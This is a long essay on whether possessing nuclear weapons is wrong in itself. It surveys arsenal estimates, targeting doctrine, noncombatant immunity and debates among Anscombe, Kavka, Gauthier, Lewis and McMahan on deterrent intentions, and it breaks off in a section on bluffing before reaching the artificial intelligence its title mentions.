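# Whether possessing nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, and whether the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence

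## What it means to call possession of nuclear weapons wrong in itself

Some moral philosophers and church bodies have held that it is wrong for a state to have nuclear weapons even if it never fires them, and Pope Francis took this view from 2017. The claim is stronger than a condemnation of nuclear war. On this view, a government with a well-guarded arsenal, a defensive policy and no wish to fight anyone is still doing wrong, and would have done wrong even if it later scrapped every weapon unused.

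Many defenders of nuclear arsenals accept that a nuclear attack on a city would be an atrocity, but argue that the weapons prevent one. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect nuclear retaliation. It succeeds when nobody fires, so an argument against firing does not seem to apply to it. Anyone who condemns possession has to explain why the wrongness of an attack that may never happen makes it wrong to prepare for one.

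### Use, threat, deployment and possession

To use a nuclear weapon is to detonate it against an enemy, and to threaten its use is to let the enemy know that one might. Governments distinguish the two in their promises. In the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the US government promises not to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against states that have none and that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deployed warhead is on a missile, or at a base with the aircraft that would carry it, while other warheads are in storage. Possession is the broadest category, since a state possesses nuclear weapons if it has usable ones under its control, wherever it keeps them and whatever it says about them.

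Israel shows why the definition leaves out spoken threats. Its government has long refused to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons, but outside analysts estimate that it has about 90 warheads, and a neighbour that believes them has reason to be careful. Pakistan has about 170 warheads and, as far as outsiders can tell, stores them all separately from its missiles. Both states possess nuclear weapons, though neither has deployed any in the sense above.

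*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to 2026, gives a breakdown by country.

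| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | a few, at times | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

All of these are estimates, and those for Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea are especially rough. The world total has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The stockpiles that armed forces could use grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026.

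### How a deterrent works

Deterrence is a state of mind in an adversary, so a government cannot own it the way it owns a missile. It can only make the adversary expect retaliation and find the prospect unbearable. The arrangements for doing this are elaborate, and the moral argument depends on their details.

Some of the weapons have to survive the enemy's best attempt to destroy them, since an arsenal that one surprise attack could wipe out would invite that attack. Countries usually protect them by putting them on submarines. The United Kingdom keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, roughly 970 of them on submarine missiles, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026).

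*Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the nine nuclear-armed states choose their targets, describes how the United States plans nuclear strikes. The president issues broad guidance, the secretary of defense turns it into objectives and restrictions, the Joint Staff assigns forces and sets out attack options, and Strategic Command writes the war plan. The current plan dates from 2012 and has been revised several times. Planners match a weapon to each target in a database and calculate the "damage expectancy" of each pairing, which is the product of four probabilities: that the weapon survives to be launched, that it reaches the target, that it functions, and that it does the required damage. If each of these were 0.9, the product would be about 0.66, and a planner who found that too low might assign a second weapon to the same target. A retaliatory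 strike is therefore much more definite than a vague readiness to hit back, because planners have already calculated the probability of destroying particular sites.

Finally, people are ready to carry out the plans. American land-based missiles are on alert every day and part of the submarine fleet is always at sea, though only the president may order a launch. The Department of Defense says the United States does not target any country day to day, because its missiles are aimed at the open ocean in peacetime. This limits the harm from an accidental launch, but the war plans remain in force.

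The choice of targets in nuclear plans matters a great deal to the ethics. Counterforce means targeting military forces, above all the enemy's nuclear forces, such as silos, submarine bases, airfields and command posts. Countervalue means targeting cities and populations, although Kristensen and colleagues warn that "city-busting" is too narrow a definition, since military writers also use the word for attacks on industries and institutions that sustain a war. A counterforce strategy needs many accurate weapons, while countervalue needs fewer and simpler ones, so states with small arsenals tend towards countervalue.

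Official American policy is counterforce. The 2024 guidance expressly disclaims any reliance on countervalue, and the government has long said that it does not purposely threaten civilians. But the first integrated American war plan, of 1962, covered at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and allied states, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected hundreds of millions of casualties. The policy may soon change. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review under way this year will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes and will feed into new presidential guidance.

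A counterforce plan does not spare cities, because command posts, ports and ministries tend to be in or near them. James Acton, a nuclear-policy analyst writing in War on the Rocks, calls the belief that counterforce targeting would always avoid cities one of two myths that distort the debate. Kristensen and colleagues judge that either strategy would kill millions of civilians, and they call the difference largely academic in humanitarian terms. American planners have known this for decades. Guidance from 1974 called for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 per cent of each enemy's war-supporting economy, and conceded that "substantial damage to residential structures and populations" might result. The planners foresaw those deaths but did not aim at them. Long before there were nuclear weapons, moral philosophers had asked whether that difference matters.

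### Noncombatant immunity, double effect and Mr Truman's degree

The best-known modern treatment is a pamphlet by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's 1956 proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik, 2024), she objected because Truman had authorised the mass murder of Japanese civilians. *The terrible ethics of nuclear weapons* (Blunt, 2023) puts the combined death toll at more than 226,000 and estimates that ten civilians died at Hiroshima for every soldier. Estimates vary considerably, but commonly cited ones for deaths by the end of 1945 are about 140,000 at Hiroshima and about 70,000 at Nagasaki.

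Anscombe (1956) stated the principle in *Mr. Truman's Degree*: "Choosing to kill the innocent as a means to your ends is always murder." She meant "murder" literally and asked readers to take every other term just as strictly.

"Innocent" here means "not harming" rather than "blameless". The innocent in a war are those who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight, so a farmer whose wheat may end up feeding soldiers is innocent and a munitions worker is not. A conscript under arms may be a decent man fighting against his will, but the enemy may still attack him, even in his sleep, because of his role. Once he surrenders, he is innocent in this sense and nobody may kill him. Noncombatant immunity is the rule that nobody may ever deliberately attack people who take no part in the fighting. Anscombe conceded that the line is hard to draw in places, but she thought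 this did not justify drawing no line, since many cases, such as a city full of children, fall well to one side of it.

The words "choosing" and "as a means" distinguish intended killing from killing that is only foreseen. An air force that attacks factories and dockyards will certainly kill some innocent people, however careful it is, but Anscombe denied that this is necessarily murder. She relied on the distinction found in the doctrine of double effect, though she did not use that term in the pamphlet. The doctrine holds that a harm one foresees but does not intend can be permissible when an equal intended harm is not. In its usual form, it requires that the act not be wrong on some other ground, that the harm be neither the aim nor the means to the aim, and that the good at stake be serious enough to justify the harm.

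In one bombing raid, a commander destroys a munitions plant, and the blast kills a thousand people living nearby. In another, a commander destroys a housing district and kills a thousand residents to frighten the government into surrender. If everyone had been out of town, the first raid would have worked just as well, but the second would have done much less to achieve its aim, because the commander was relying on the deaths to frighten the government.

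Anscombe regarded Hiroshima and Nagasaki as plain cases of the second sort. If an attacker can hit what he wants only by targeting something that includes large numbers of innocent people, she wrote, he cannot very well say that they died by accident, and his action is murder. She also held that unscrupulousness about the likely deaths can turn an otherwise lawful raid into murder. Blunt reaches a similar verdict by drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who requires attackers not to intend civilian deaths and to take due care to reduce them, even at some risk to their own soldiers. Blunt grants that Hiroshima was a legitimate military target but condemns the attack because nobody took that care.

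The standard defence of Truman is that the bombs saved lives. Military planners feared more than a million casualties in an invasion of Japan, and the writer Paul Fussell, a veteran of the European war, thanked God for the bomb on behalf of the men who would have had to land. Anscombe agreed that, given the conditions, the bombing had probably averted a great many deaths. But she replied that the Allies had created those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender when they knew that Japan had twice asked Stalin to mediate. More fundamentally, she held that some acts are ruled out whatever they would achieve. People who judge acts wholly by their consequences reject this. They can also ask why the bomber's state of mind should make so much difference when the person in the housing district and the person beside the factory are equally dead.

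She thought pacifism was false, and also harmful because people who come to believe that all killing in war is wicked but fight anyway lose their sense that some killings are worse than others.

### Three readings of "inherently wrong"

Anscombe mentioned stockpiles only in passing. She wrote that factories were now making weapons whose sole purpose was to massacre cities, but that the weapons did not make the people responsible murderous: "they have them because they are murderous." If these bombs were taken away, she argued, the same people would use other bombs. So on her account the evil is in what the owners are prepared to do, and the weapons are a symptom of it.

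That is one thing "wrong in itself" could mean when applied to possession. There are at least two others, and much of the confusion in the debate arises because people switch between them.

Calling possession wrong in itself might mean that it is wrong whatever the holder plans. A government that had sincerely renounced any use of its warheads and locked them in a vault would still be doing wrong, because nuclear weapons have no decent purpose and nobody should own them. This is the most literal reading and the hardest to defend. Russia has about 1,020 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it takes apart between 50 and 200 a year, so the work would take roughly five to twenty years. A state that disarmed completely would also need time to dismantle its warheads, and it seems odd to say that it continues the original wrong throughout, when it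 is doing the only thing anyone could ask of it. A defender can reply that possession stops being wrong once the owner has resolved to destroy the warheads, but that makes the wrong depend on the owner's plans, which this reading denies.

On a second reading, possession is wrong because every working arsenal includes a plan to kill innocent people on a vast scale. Warheads without targets, crews and orders deter nobody who knows the facts, so a government that wants deterrence must supply all three. The wrongness then belongs to possession as states actually practise it. The Catholic philosopher Tollefsen (2022) takes this view in his essay *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, saying that maintaining a nuclear arsenal violates the norms of war because it involves a conditional intent to kill innocents. Because the argument depends on every working arsenal including such a plan, it is vulnerable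 to a single counterexample: one nuclear-armed state without a plan would show that a state can possess nuclear weapons without one.

The speaker may instead mean that possession is dangerous. Weapons can go off by mistake, officers can misread radar screens and leaders can panic, so some chance of catastrophe remains as long as the weapons exist. Francis's 2017 sentence seems to reflect this concern, since he mentioned the risk of accidental detonation before condemning possession, and Tollefsen notes that the stated reasons sound more prudential than the absolute prohibition that Anscombe defended. But this reading stretches the phrase "in itself", because the chance of disaster varies and a sufficiently safe arsenal might escape the charge. The most one can say is that no institution run by human beings will reduce that chance to zero.

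### The form of the argument

For all their differences, the arguments against possession share a skeleton:

1. Using nuclear weapons is wrong.
2. Possessing them is tied to using them by X.
3. If an act is wrong, then whatever is tied to it by X is wrong as well.
4. So possessing nuclear weapons is wrong.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which people often leave out. X has to make that step believable and also be true of actual arsenals. The obvious candidate is capability, since whoever has the weapons is able to use them, but this is far too weak to make the third step believable. Anyone with a kitchen knife is able to stab someone, and nobody concludes that kitchen knives are wrong to own.

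Three arguments that possessing nuclear weapons is wrong in itself have attracted serious defenders. According to the argument from intention, the holder intends to kill innocent people if certain things happen, and it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Philosophers call this rule the Wrongful Intentions Principle. According to the argument from hostages, the holder uses the exposed lives of civilians to control their government, and this wrongs those civilians now, whether or not the holder would ever carry out the threat. According to the argument from risk, possession exposes people to a chance of mass death without their consent.

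The opening premise is doubtful if it covers every conceivable use. A small warhead used against a warship in mid-ocean might kill no civilians, and Tollefsen allows that tactical weapons might have a place in a permissible deterrent. Blunt's claim that there is "almost no scenario" without foreseeable and avoidable civilian deaths is strong, but it still allows for exceptions. The premise is more defensible if it says only that the uses for which states actually keep their arsenals are wrong. If the argument's other steps hold, this narrower premise is enough to condemn existing arsenals, though it would not apply to a state whose weapons and plans were limited to the exceptions.

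How much of Anscombe's view a person must accept also depends on the choice of X. At full strength, the argument from intention relies on her view that deliberately killing the innocent is forbidden no matter what it would prevent. Someone who thinks Truman was right to drop the bombs will reject that view and may find nothing wrong with planning to do the same in a comparable emergency. The argument from risk requires only the premises that a nuclear war would be terrible and that people have some claim not to be exposed to the risk of one, so Truman's defenders could accept it as readily as his critics.

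## The argument from intention: planning a massacre one hopes never to commit

According to the argument from intention, the people who run a nuclear deterrent have a conditional intention, meaning a settled intention to do something if a stated condition comes about. They hope that no enemy ever attacks, but what they intend to do if one does is a massacre. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, called this the most familiar moral objection to deterrence and probably the most widely accepted. It goes like this:

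1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state must threaten in order to deter.
2. If an act would be wrong under certain conditions, it is wrong to intend to do it should they arise.
3. Nuclear deterrence is credible only if somebody conditionally intends to use the weapons in those ways.
4. So nuclear deterrence is wrong.

McMahan bases premise 1 on noncombatant immunity and on the just war rule against harm out of proportion to the expected good. He grants that a few limited strikes might obey both, but deterrence ultimately depends on much larger threats, and even a small threat frightens the enemy mainly because the fighting might escalate. Premise 3 is more controversial, since a government might try to bluff. McMahan thinks the crews who would fire the weapons must intend to do so, and one can grant him that for the sake of argument. The conclusion depends most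 on premise 2.

### Why intending a murder is wrong

Premise 2 is what the American philosopher Gregory Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He remarked that philosophers rarely stated it or argued for it because it seemed so obvious.

He suggested why it does. Suppose a man is about to commit a murder he has planned when his intended victim dies of a heart attack. Nobody thinks better of him for that. If he had changed his mind instead, people would say he had corrected a moral failing, so he must have had that failing while he still planned to kill. People also tend to treat an intention as the beginning of the act, so the planning shares in the wrongness of the killing.

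This also holds when the plan is conditional. Kavka imagines a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. By luck, the neighbour never does, but the man is still as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and killed the neighbour. According to the argument from intention, a nuclear-armed government is in much the same position, since only another government's restraint keeps it from carrying out its plan.

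McMahan considered possible reasons for the principle. One is that intending a wrong makes a person more likely to do it. That is usually true, but a deterrent intention is meant to prevent the occasion for acting on it, so it may make the wrong less likely, in which case this reason counts in favour of the intention. Another is that such intentions corrupt the people who have them. McMahan found this bizarre as an objection to deterrence because it treats the offenders as the victims, as though the policy were wrong because it harmed President Reagan or Mrs Thatcher. He thought commitment was a better explanation. Someone who intends an act is as committed to it as someone who does it, and if the act never happens, that is because of circumstances he did not fully control.

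The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez (1982) also objected to the American deterrent because the threat contained an intent to kill. He did not object to the weapons being deadly or nuclear, or to the aim of deterrence.

### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Kavka agreed that the principle looks obvious, but described a case where it seems false. A nation faces a hostile superpower, and the threat of nuclear retaliation is its only reliable protection. The threat will work if the nation means it, but a bluff would probably fail because leaks or spies would reveal it. Yet if the enemy struck anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

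He called this a special deterrent situation. A person is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- She probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people if she is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- Both the offence and the retaliation would do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
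- If the offence happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka expected such situations to be rare, because bluffing usually works. But he noted that strategists often claimed nuclear deterrence required a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the Cold War might have been such a situation.

Forming the intention to retaliate can look right because it may reduce expected deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country without a deterrent has a 10 per cent chance of suffering an attack that would kill 10 million people. A sincere threat would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, but if the attack came anyway, the country would retaliate and kill another 50 million. Expected deaths, the chance of an attack multiplied by the deaths it would lead to, would still fall from 1 million to 60,000.

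| Policy | Chance of attack | Deaths if the attack comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10% | 10 million | 1,000,000 |
| Sincere threat | 0.1% | 60 million | 60,000 |

The threat reduces expected deaths by 940,000, and it would still reduce them as long as the chance of attack under the threat stayed below about 1.7 per cent. But if the attack comes anyway, ten million people are dead whatever the country does next, and retaliating would kill 50 million more and save nobody. A country that formed the intention to retaliate out of concern for human life would then have to refrain from retaliating for the same reason.

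On these figures, the benefits and the dangers also go to different people. The country's own expected deaths fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000, while those in the attacking country rise from zero to 50,000.

This example does not strictly meet Kavka's 1978 conditions, because the retaliation does five times as much harm as the attack. It fits the revised version in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), which requires only that a utilitarian weighing of the harms and their probabilities substantially favour having the intention.

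Arithmetic alone cannot show that forming the intention is right, so Kavka added the moral assumption that when an enormous amount is at stake, the most useful act is the right one. He limited this assumption to cases in which the stakes are harms, people will probably suffer serious injustice if nobody acts, and the act carries no more than a small risk (one in a thousand in the example) of leading to something inherently evil. The last limit was a concession to absolutists, who hold that some acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are always wrong.

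### Right to intend, wrong to do

If the assumption is sound, it can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do, which contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Kavka explained the conflict by noting that the principle judges an intention entirely by the act intended. This is reasonable in ordinary life, because an intention has few effects except through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention has what he called autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone acts on it. A leader may form such an intention with no wish to retaliate, only because having it will deter the enemy.

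A second paradox is that a leader who is both good and rational cannot form the intention to retaliate. She knows that after an attack she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If she is still disposed to fire, either she would not treat those reasons as conclusive, and is not good, or she would, and is not rational. She could vow to retaliate, but Kavka denied that this would give her a rational intention, because a rational intention has to come from reasons for doing the thing intended, and all her reasons are for having the intention. A vengeful leader could form the intention, so there can be a right act that some bad people are able to perform and no good and rational person is. This conflicts with most people's assumption that the right thing to do is whatever a good person would do.

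The good leader can still try to become worse, which is Kavka's third paradox. Strategists had already suggested that a defender whose threats nobody believed might hand the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka pointed out that she could also hand it to her own future self. She might undergo re-education in the hope of coming to care more about retribution than about innocent lives, much as a lazy student goes to a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. If enough lives are at stake, she ought to try, so a person can be morally required to corrupt herself. For the same reason, a government that already has the necessary vengefulness might be wrong to get rid of it, and Kavka thought the nuclear powers might be in that position.

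Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity makes no sense, because someone who acts justifiably keeps her integrity. Kavka replied that people can also lose virtue without doing wrong, by starting a process they expect to make them worse, and that they may have good reasons to start it. He admitted that this conclusion was still hard to accept, and ended the paper without a solution that satisfied him.

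Most of the later discussion has been about whether it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. In his 1987 book Kavka presented the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Retaliation would be wrong if the attack came.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- If it would be wrong to do something under certain conditions, it is wrong to form the intention to do it should they arise.

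Each of the claims has had able philosophers willing to give it up.

### The intention is wrong after all

Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher who wrote against the nuclear deterrent from the 1960s onwards, kept the Wrongful Intentions Principle and concluded that nobody may form the intention to retaliate. In Kavka's reconstruction of his argument, a government that was certain the attack would never come would have only an idle plan to retaliate, and could not properly be said to intend anything. A government that is not certain accepts that it may commit the massacre, which is wrong. Kavka replies that Kenny never shows why anything short of certainty should make the intention wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something terrible might be worth accepting to avoid a one-in-ten chance of suffering it.

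Kenny was familiar with this kind of reply. In a passage that McMahan quotes, he described defenders of the deterrent as treating the willingness to massacre as "a slight and almost metaphysical evil", to be counted against the deterrent along with the cost of the missiles. He objected that a willingness to commit mass murder cannot be weighed against benefits in this way.

*Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), by the Catholic philosophers Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, develops this argument at length. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who considered it the most important contribution to the debate up to then, reports that they start from what they call common morality, meaning the moral teaching of the Torah as Christians have handed it down. In their view, it gives the West a duty to resist the Soviet Union but also absolutely forbids the intent to kill innocent people.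 They admitted that the two are hard to reconcile. They thought the West should give up its nuclear deterrent even though they expected it would then suffer Finlandization at best, remaining independent in name while deferring to Moscow, and at worst the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia.

An absolutist who shares Anscombe's view of murder, and who thinks that intending one is already wrong, can reject Kavka's calculation without disputing the figure of 60,000. Kavka acknowledged this in a footnote. His assumption permits a small risk of doing something inherently evil, but an absolutist who considers forming the intention evil in itself would not accept that as a justification.

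Finnis, Boyle and Grisez defend the absolute prohibition on killing the innocent largely by attacking consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make acts right or wrong. Michael Walzer had allowed that a country facing an enemy like the Nazis might kill innocent people in an extreme emergency. They reply that this is consequentialism applied to a special case, so it fails if consequentialism is false. But a person can reject consequentialism and still think that a very strong rule against killing the innocent gives way when the alternative is bad enough. The just war scholar James Turner Johnson made a related complaint in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, a review of their book and one other. He said they had conflated a historically contingent, prudential principle with the absolute commandment not to slay the innocent.

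Other defenders of the Wrongful Intentions Principle have relied on examples. James Sterba pointed to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. He expects you to pay and hopes he won't have to shoot, yet his intention is plainly wrong. Kavka objected that this gunman is not preventing any injustice. Suppose you had stolen the money from him, and he needs it for an emergency operation to save his child's life. Kavka thought that forming the intention would then no longer be clearly wrong. He may be right, but the revised story mainly makes it easier to excuse the threat. Many people who would let the father threaten you would still hope that he did not intend to shoot.

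Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, offered a subtler argument, which Kavka took more seriously. It compares two imaginary defence systems, each able to deflect half of an enemy's incoming missiles. The first can only return missiles to their launch sites. The second can send them to any target, and its owner has chosen the enemy's cities. If the launch sites are close to cities, the two systems might kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin thought a state could permissibly deploy the first but not the second, because only the owner of the second exposes civilians to death as a means of deterrence.

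Kavka agreed that the owners differ. If the enemy moved its launch sites far from any city, the owner of the first system would accept less deterrence rather than put civilians back in danger, and the owner of the second would not. But he thought this showed only that one of them had better values. He argued that if dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could hurt someone in the street. The comparison does not fully answer Dworkin's point, because the person throwing the dynamite would be just as safe if the street were empty, whereas a government that deters by threatening cities needs people to be living in them.

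### Carrying out the threat becomes right

David Gauthier also kept the link between intention and act, but he reasoned in the opposite direction, from intention to act. According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier held that forming an intention is rational if it best serves a person's aims, and that if forming it is rational, so is acting on it. Gauthier was writing about rationality, but the same argument could also be made about morality. Dworkin said that he and Gauthier agreed at least that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

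This sounds perverse when the act is a nuclear strike that helps nobody. The appeal is easier to see in a gentler example that Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. His neighbour knows this and can tell whether a promise is sincere. If the farmer always does whatever is best for him from that point on, he cannot sincerely promise to help, so he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He should judge whole courses of action, and the best one open to him is to promise help and then give it, since he cannot promise sincerely while planning to break the promise.

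Applied to deterrence, this reasoning implies that a government cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. If the best available policy includes a sincere threat, retaliation must be rational as part of that policy.

The farmer who keeps his promise is still better off than if he had never made it, because he had help with his own harvest. A government that retaliates after its threat has failed, however, has gained nothing from the threat and is about to do great harm for the sake of a policy that did not work. Gauthier said that the 1994 paper sometimes departed significantly from his earlier work, including his 1984 paper on deterrence.

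Kavka thought he had a conclusive counterexample to the general rule. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very ill for a day. If you have the intention at midnight, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink the toxin. The money gives you a good reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you already have it, and Kavka says that drinking the toxin would then surely be irrational. A follower of Gauthier will answer that anyone who knows she will reason like that in the afternoon cannot form the intention at midnight. That may be true, but it hardly shows that she should drink the toxin.

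Gauthier also argued that rational people would do better if retaliation were rational, because they could then deter more effectively. Kavka replied that a trait can benefit people without being rational. If an eccentric billionaire gave a fortune to everyone with some irrational trait, other people would have good reason to acquire it, but the trait would still be irrational.

More recently, MacIntosh tried to rescue Gauthier's idea in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (*Ethics*, 2013). He proposes that when forming an intention would serve a person's aim, it is rational for her to change the aim first, so that carrying out the intention would serve the new one. Someone who needs others to trust her promises, for example, should come to care more about keeping them than about her original goals. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh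 argues that their view leads to contradictions. His proposal removes the conflict between intending and acting, but a leader who followed it in Kavka's situation would have to make herself want to retaliate, which is very close to what Kavka called corruption.

### Letting both judgements stand

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, saw no need to resolve the conflict. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so we can consistently call the first right and the second wrong. He admitted that, sadly, the first act may cause the second.

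The people involved are harder to judge. If American deterrence worked as Kavka imagined, the missile and submarine crews did the right thing by forming the intention, and doing so made them ready to commit a pointless massacre. Lewis called them patriots and benefactors, and also fiends. He saw no more need for a single verdict on them than on a Nazi who faithfully follows his conscience when it tells him to kill Jews. One can admire his sense of duty while detesting his error. Lewis, an atheist, wrote that if anyone has to decide whether such a man is good overall, it is God at the last judgement.

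Kavka reached a similar conclusion in 1987. He proposed restricting the Wrongful Intentions Principle so that it does not apply to deterrent intentions in his special situations, and perhaps not to any intention whose good effects come from having it and whose bad effects come from carrying it out. He denied that forming such an intention must be wrong, though he allowed that there is something wrong with the intention itself and with the character of a person who has it. To anyone who thinks the principle has no exceptions, this one will look invented to fit the case. Kavka's defence was that people's confidence in the principle comes from ordinary plans to do wrong, and that nobody had a case like this in mind when they first accepted it.

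If Lewis and Kavka are right, the argument from intention fails as a general argument against deterrence. Kavka pointed out that to prove deterrence permissible, one would still have to show that it does more good than harm and answer any other moral objections.

Lewis went further and denied that the paradox applied to actual American policy. The paradox depends on a commander who knows that retaliation would achieve nothing, and he thought it preposterous that anyone could know this in the middle of a nuclear war. The president would not know how much of the country was left, what weapons the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Launching a counterattack might well be right, as the best gamble available. Lewis hoped and believed that American officers intended to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right, and he thought this was frightening enough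 to deter anyone. Plans for massive attacks did not trouble him much, since planners prepare many options that nobody may intend to use.

This is a reasonable point about uncertainty, but it helps only people who judge the counterattack, as Lewis did, by what it might achieve. He accepted that it would kill vast numbers of people in the Soviet bloc, whom he regarded as fellow victims of their rulers, and still thought it could be justified. Kenny or Grisez would say that if the deaths are part of the plan, the hope of saving the country does not make it right to intend them.

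### An opponent of deterrence who rejects the argument

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but he thought that people who relied on the argument from intention had misidentified what was wrong with the policy.

McMahan began by asking whether the prohibition on intending to use nuclear weapons is absolute. If it is not, a defender of deterrence can call the intention a lesser evil, worth accepting for the sake of peace and freedom, and the discussion turns to consequences. If it is absolute, he argued, running a deterrent successfully for decades is just as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, because absolute duties have no excusing conditions and breaching one is therefore as wrong as breaching another. He thought this conclusion absurd. He also suspected that defenders of the argument did not really believe it, since several of them did not demand that their countries disarm at once.

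An absolutist can fairly answer the charge of absurdity by pointing out that two acts can both be forbidden in all circumstances without being equally grave. McMahan himself allows that killing a hundred people may be worse than killing one, even if both are always forbidden. He replies that the argument still treats having a deterrent and using it as alike in their intrinsic moral character, but an absolutist need not accept that.

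His examples are more damaging. Two small countries, Sinceria and Incertia, both rely on nuclear weapons to deter a hostile power. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate. Incertia's leaders accept the argument from intention, so they have deliberately not decided what they would do, though they know they might fire if attacked. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack them. McMahan gives no figures, but suppose that Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 4 per cent chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then twice as likely to commit the massacre, at 2 per cent against 1 per cent, yet the argument from intention applies only to Sinceria.

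One could reply that Incertia is doing wrong for some other reason, and that no single argument has to cover every wrong. McMahan's next case is harder to answer, because the argument seems to imply that something innocent is wrong. He imagines leading a state that will probably suffer a nuclear attack unless it has a deterrent. He alone can release the weapons, and he knows that he would never do so. His officers do not know this, and they intend to fire if he gives the order. Having the deterrent would probably save millions of lives, with no risk that his country would use the weapons, so it seems to be his duty to have it. But the policy requires the officers to have the forbidden intention, so by the argument from intention the policy is wrong.

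McMahan argues that if a leader is blameless because only his officers intend a massacre, then the citizens of a democracy may also insist on a nuclear deterrent, so long as their leaders and soldiers do the intending for them. Few people who put forward the argument from intention would be happy with that conclusion.

McMahan concluded that the cases differ in the risk that somebody will deliberately use the weapons, which is considerable for Incertia and zero for the bluffing leader. He therefore proposed replacing the Wrongful Intentions Principle with the rule that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks having others do it in one's name. Any deterrent that the citizens of a democracy could support would carry some risk of mass killing with their authorisation, so they have a strong moral reason not to support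 one. He allowed that the rule could give way if abandoning deterrence would have far worse consequences than keeping it. Whether it did would depend partly on how great the risk of use was.

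## Whether a state can hold the weapons without intending to kill civilians

The argument from intention against possessing nuclear weapons succeeds only if a state cannot have them without planning to kill civilians. A state would be a counterexample if its leader had privately resolved never to fire the weapons, if its armed forces aimed only at military targets, or if it kept the weapons without making any plans for them.

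### Bluffing, and Britain's sealed letters

Dworkin describes a bluffing government as one that has the same arsenal as any other nuclear power but has secretly decided never to use it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government is bluffing. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), an article in the Catholic journal Blackfriars, conceded that it was very difficult to show that Western governments really intended to use their weapons immorally.

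A bluff would be hard to keep secret. Kavka thought it might fail if the defender was a group that made decisions collectively, and the philosopher Michael Clark thinks it probably would fail in a democracy. The secret would be safest with one person, but ministers would have to discuss the decision, and some of them would later fall out or write memoirs.

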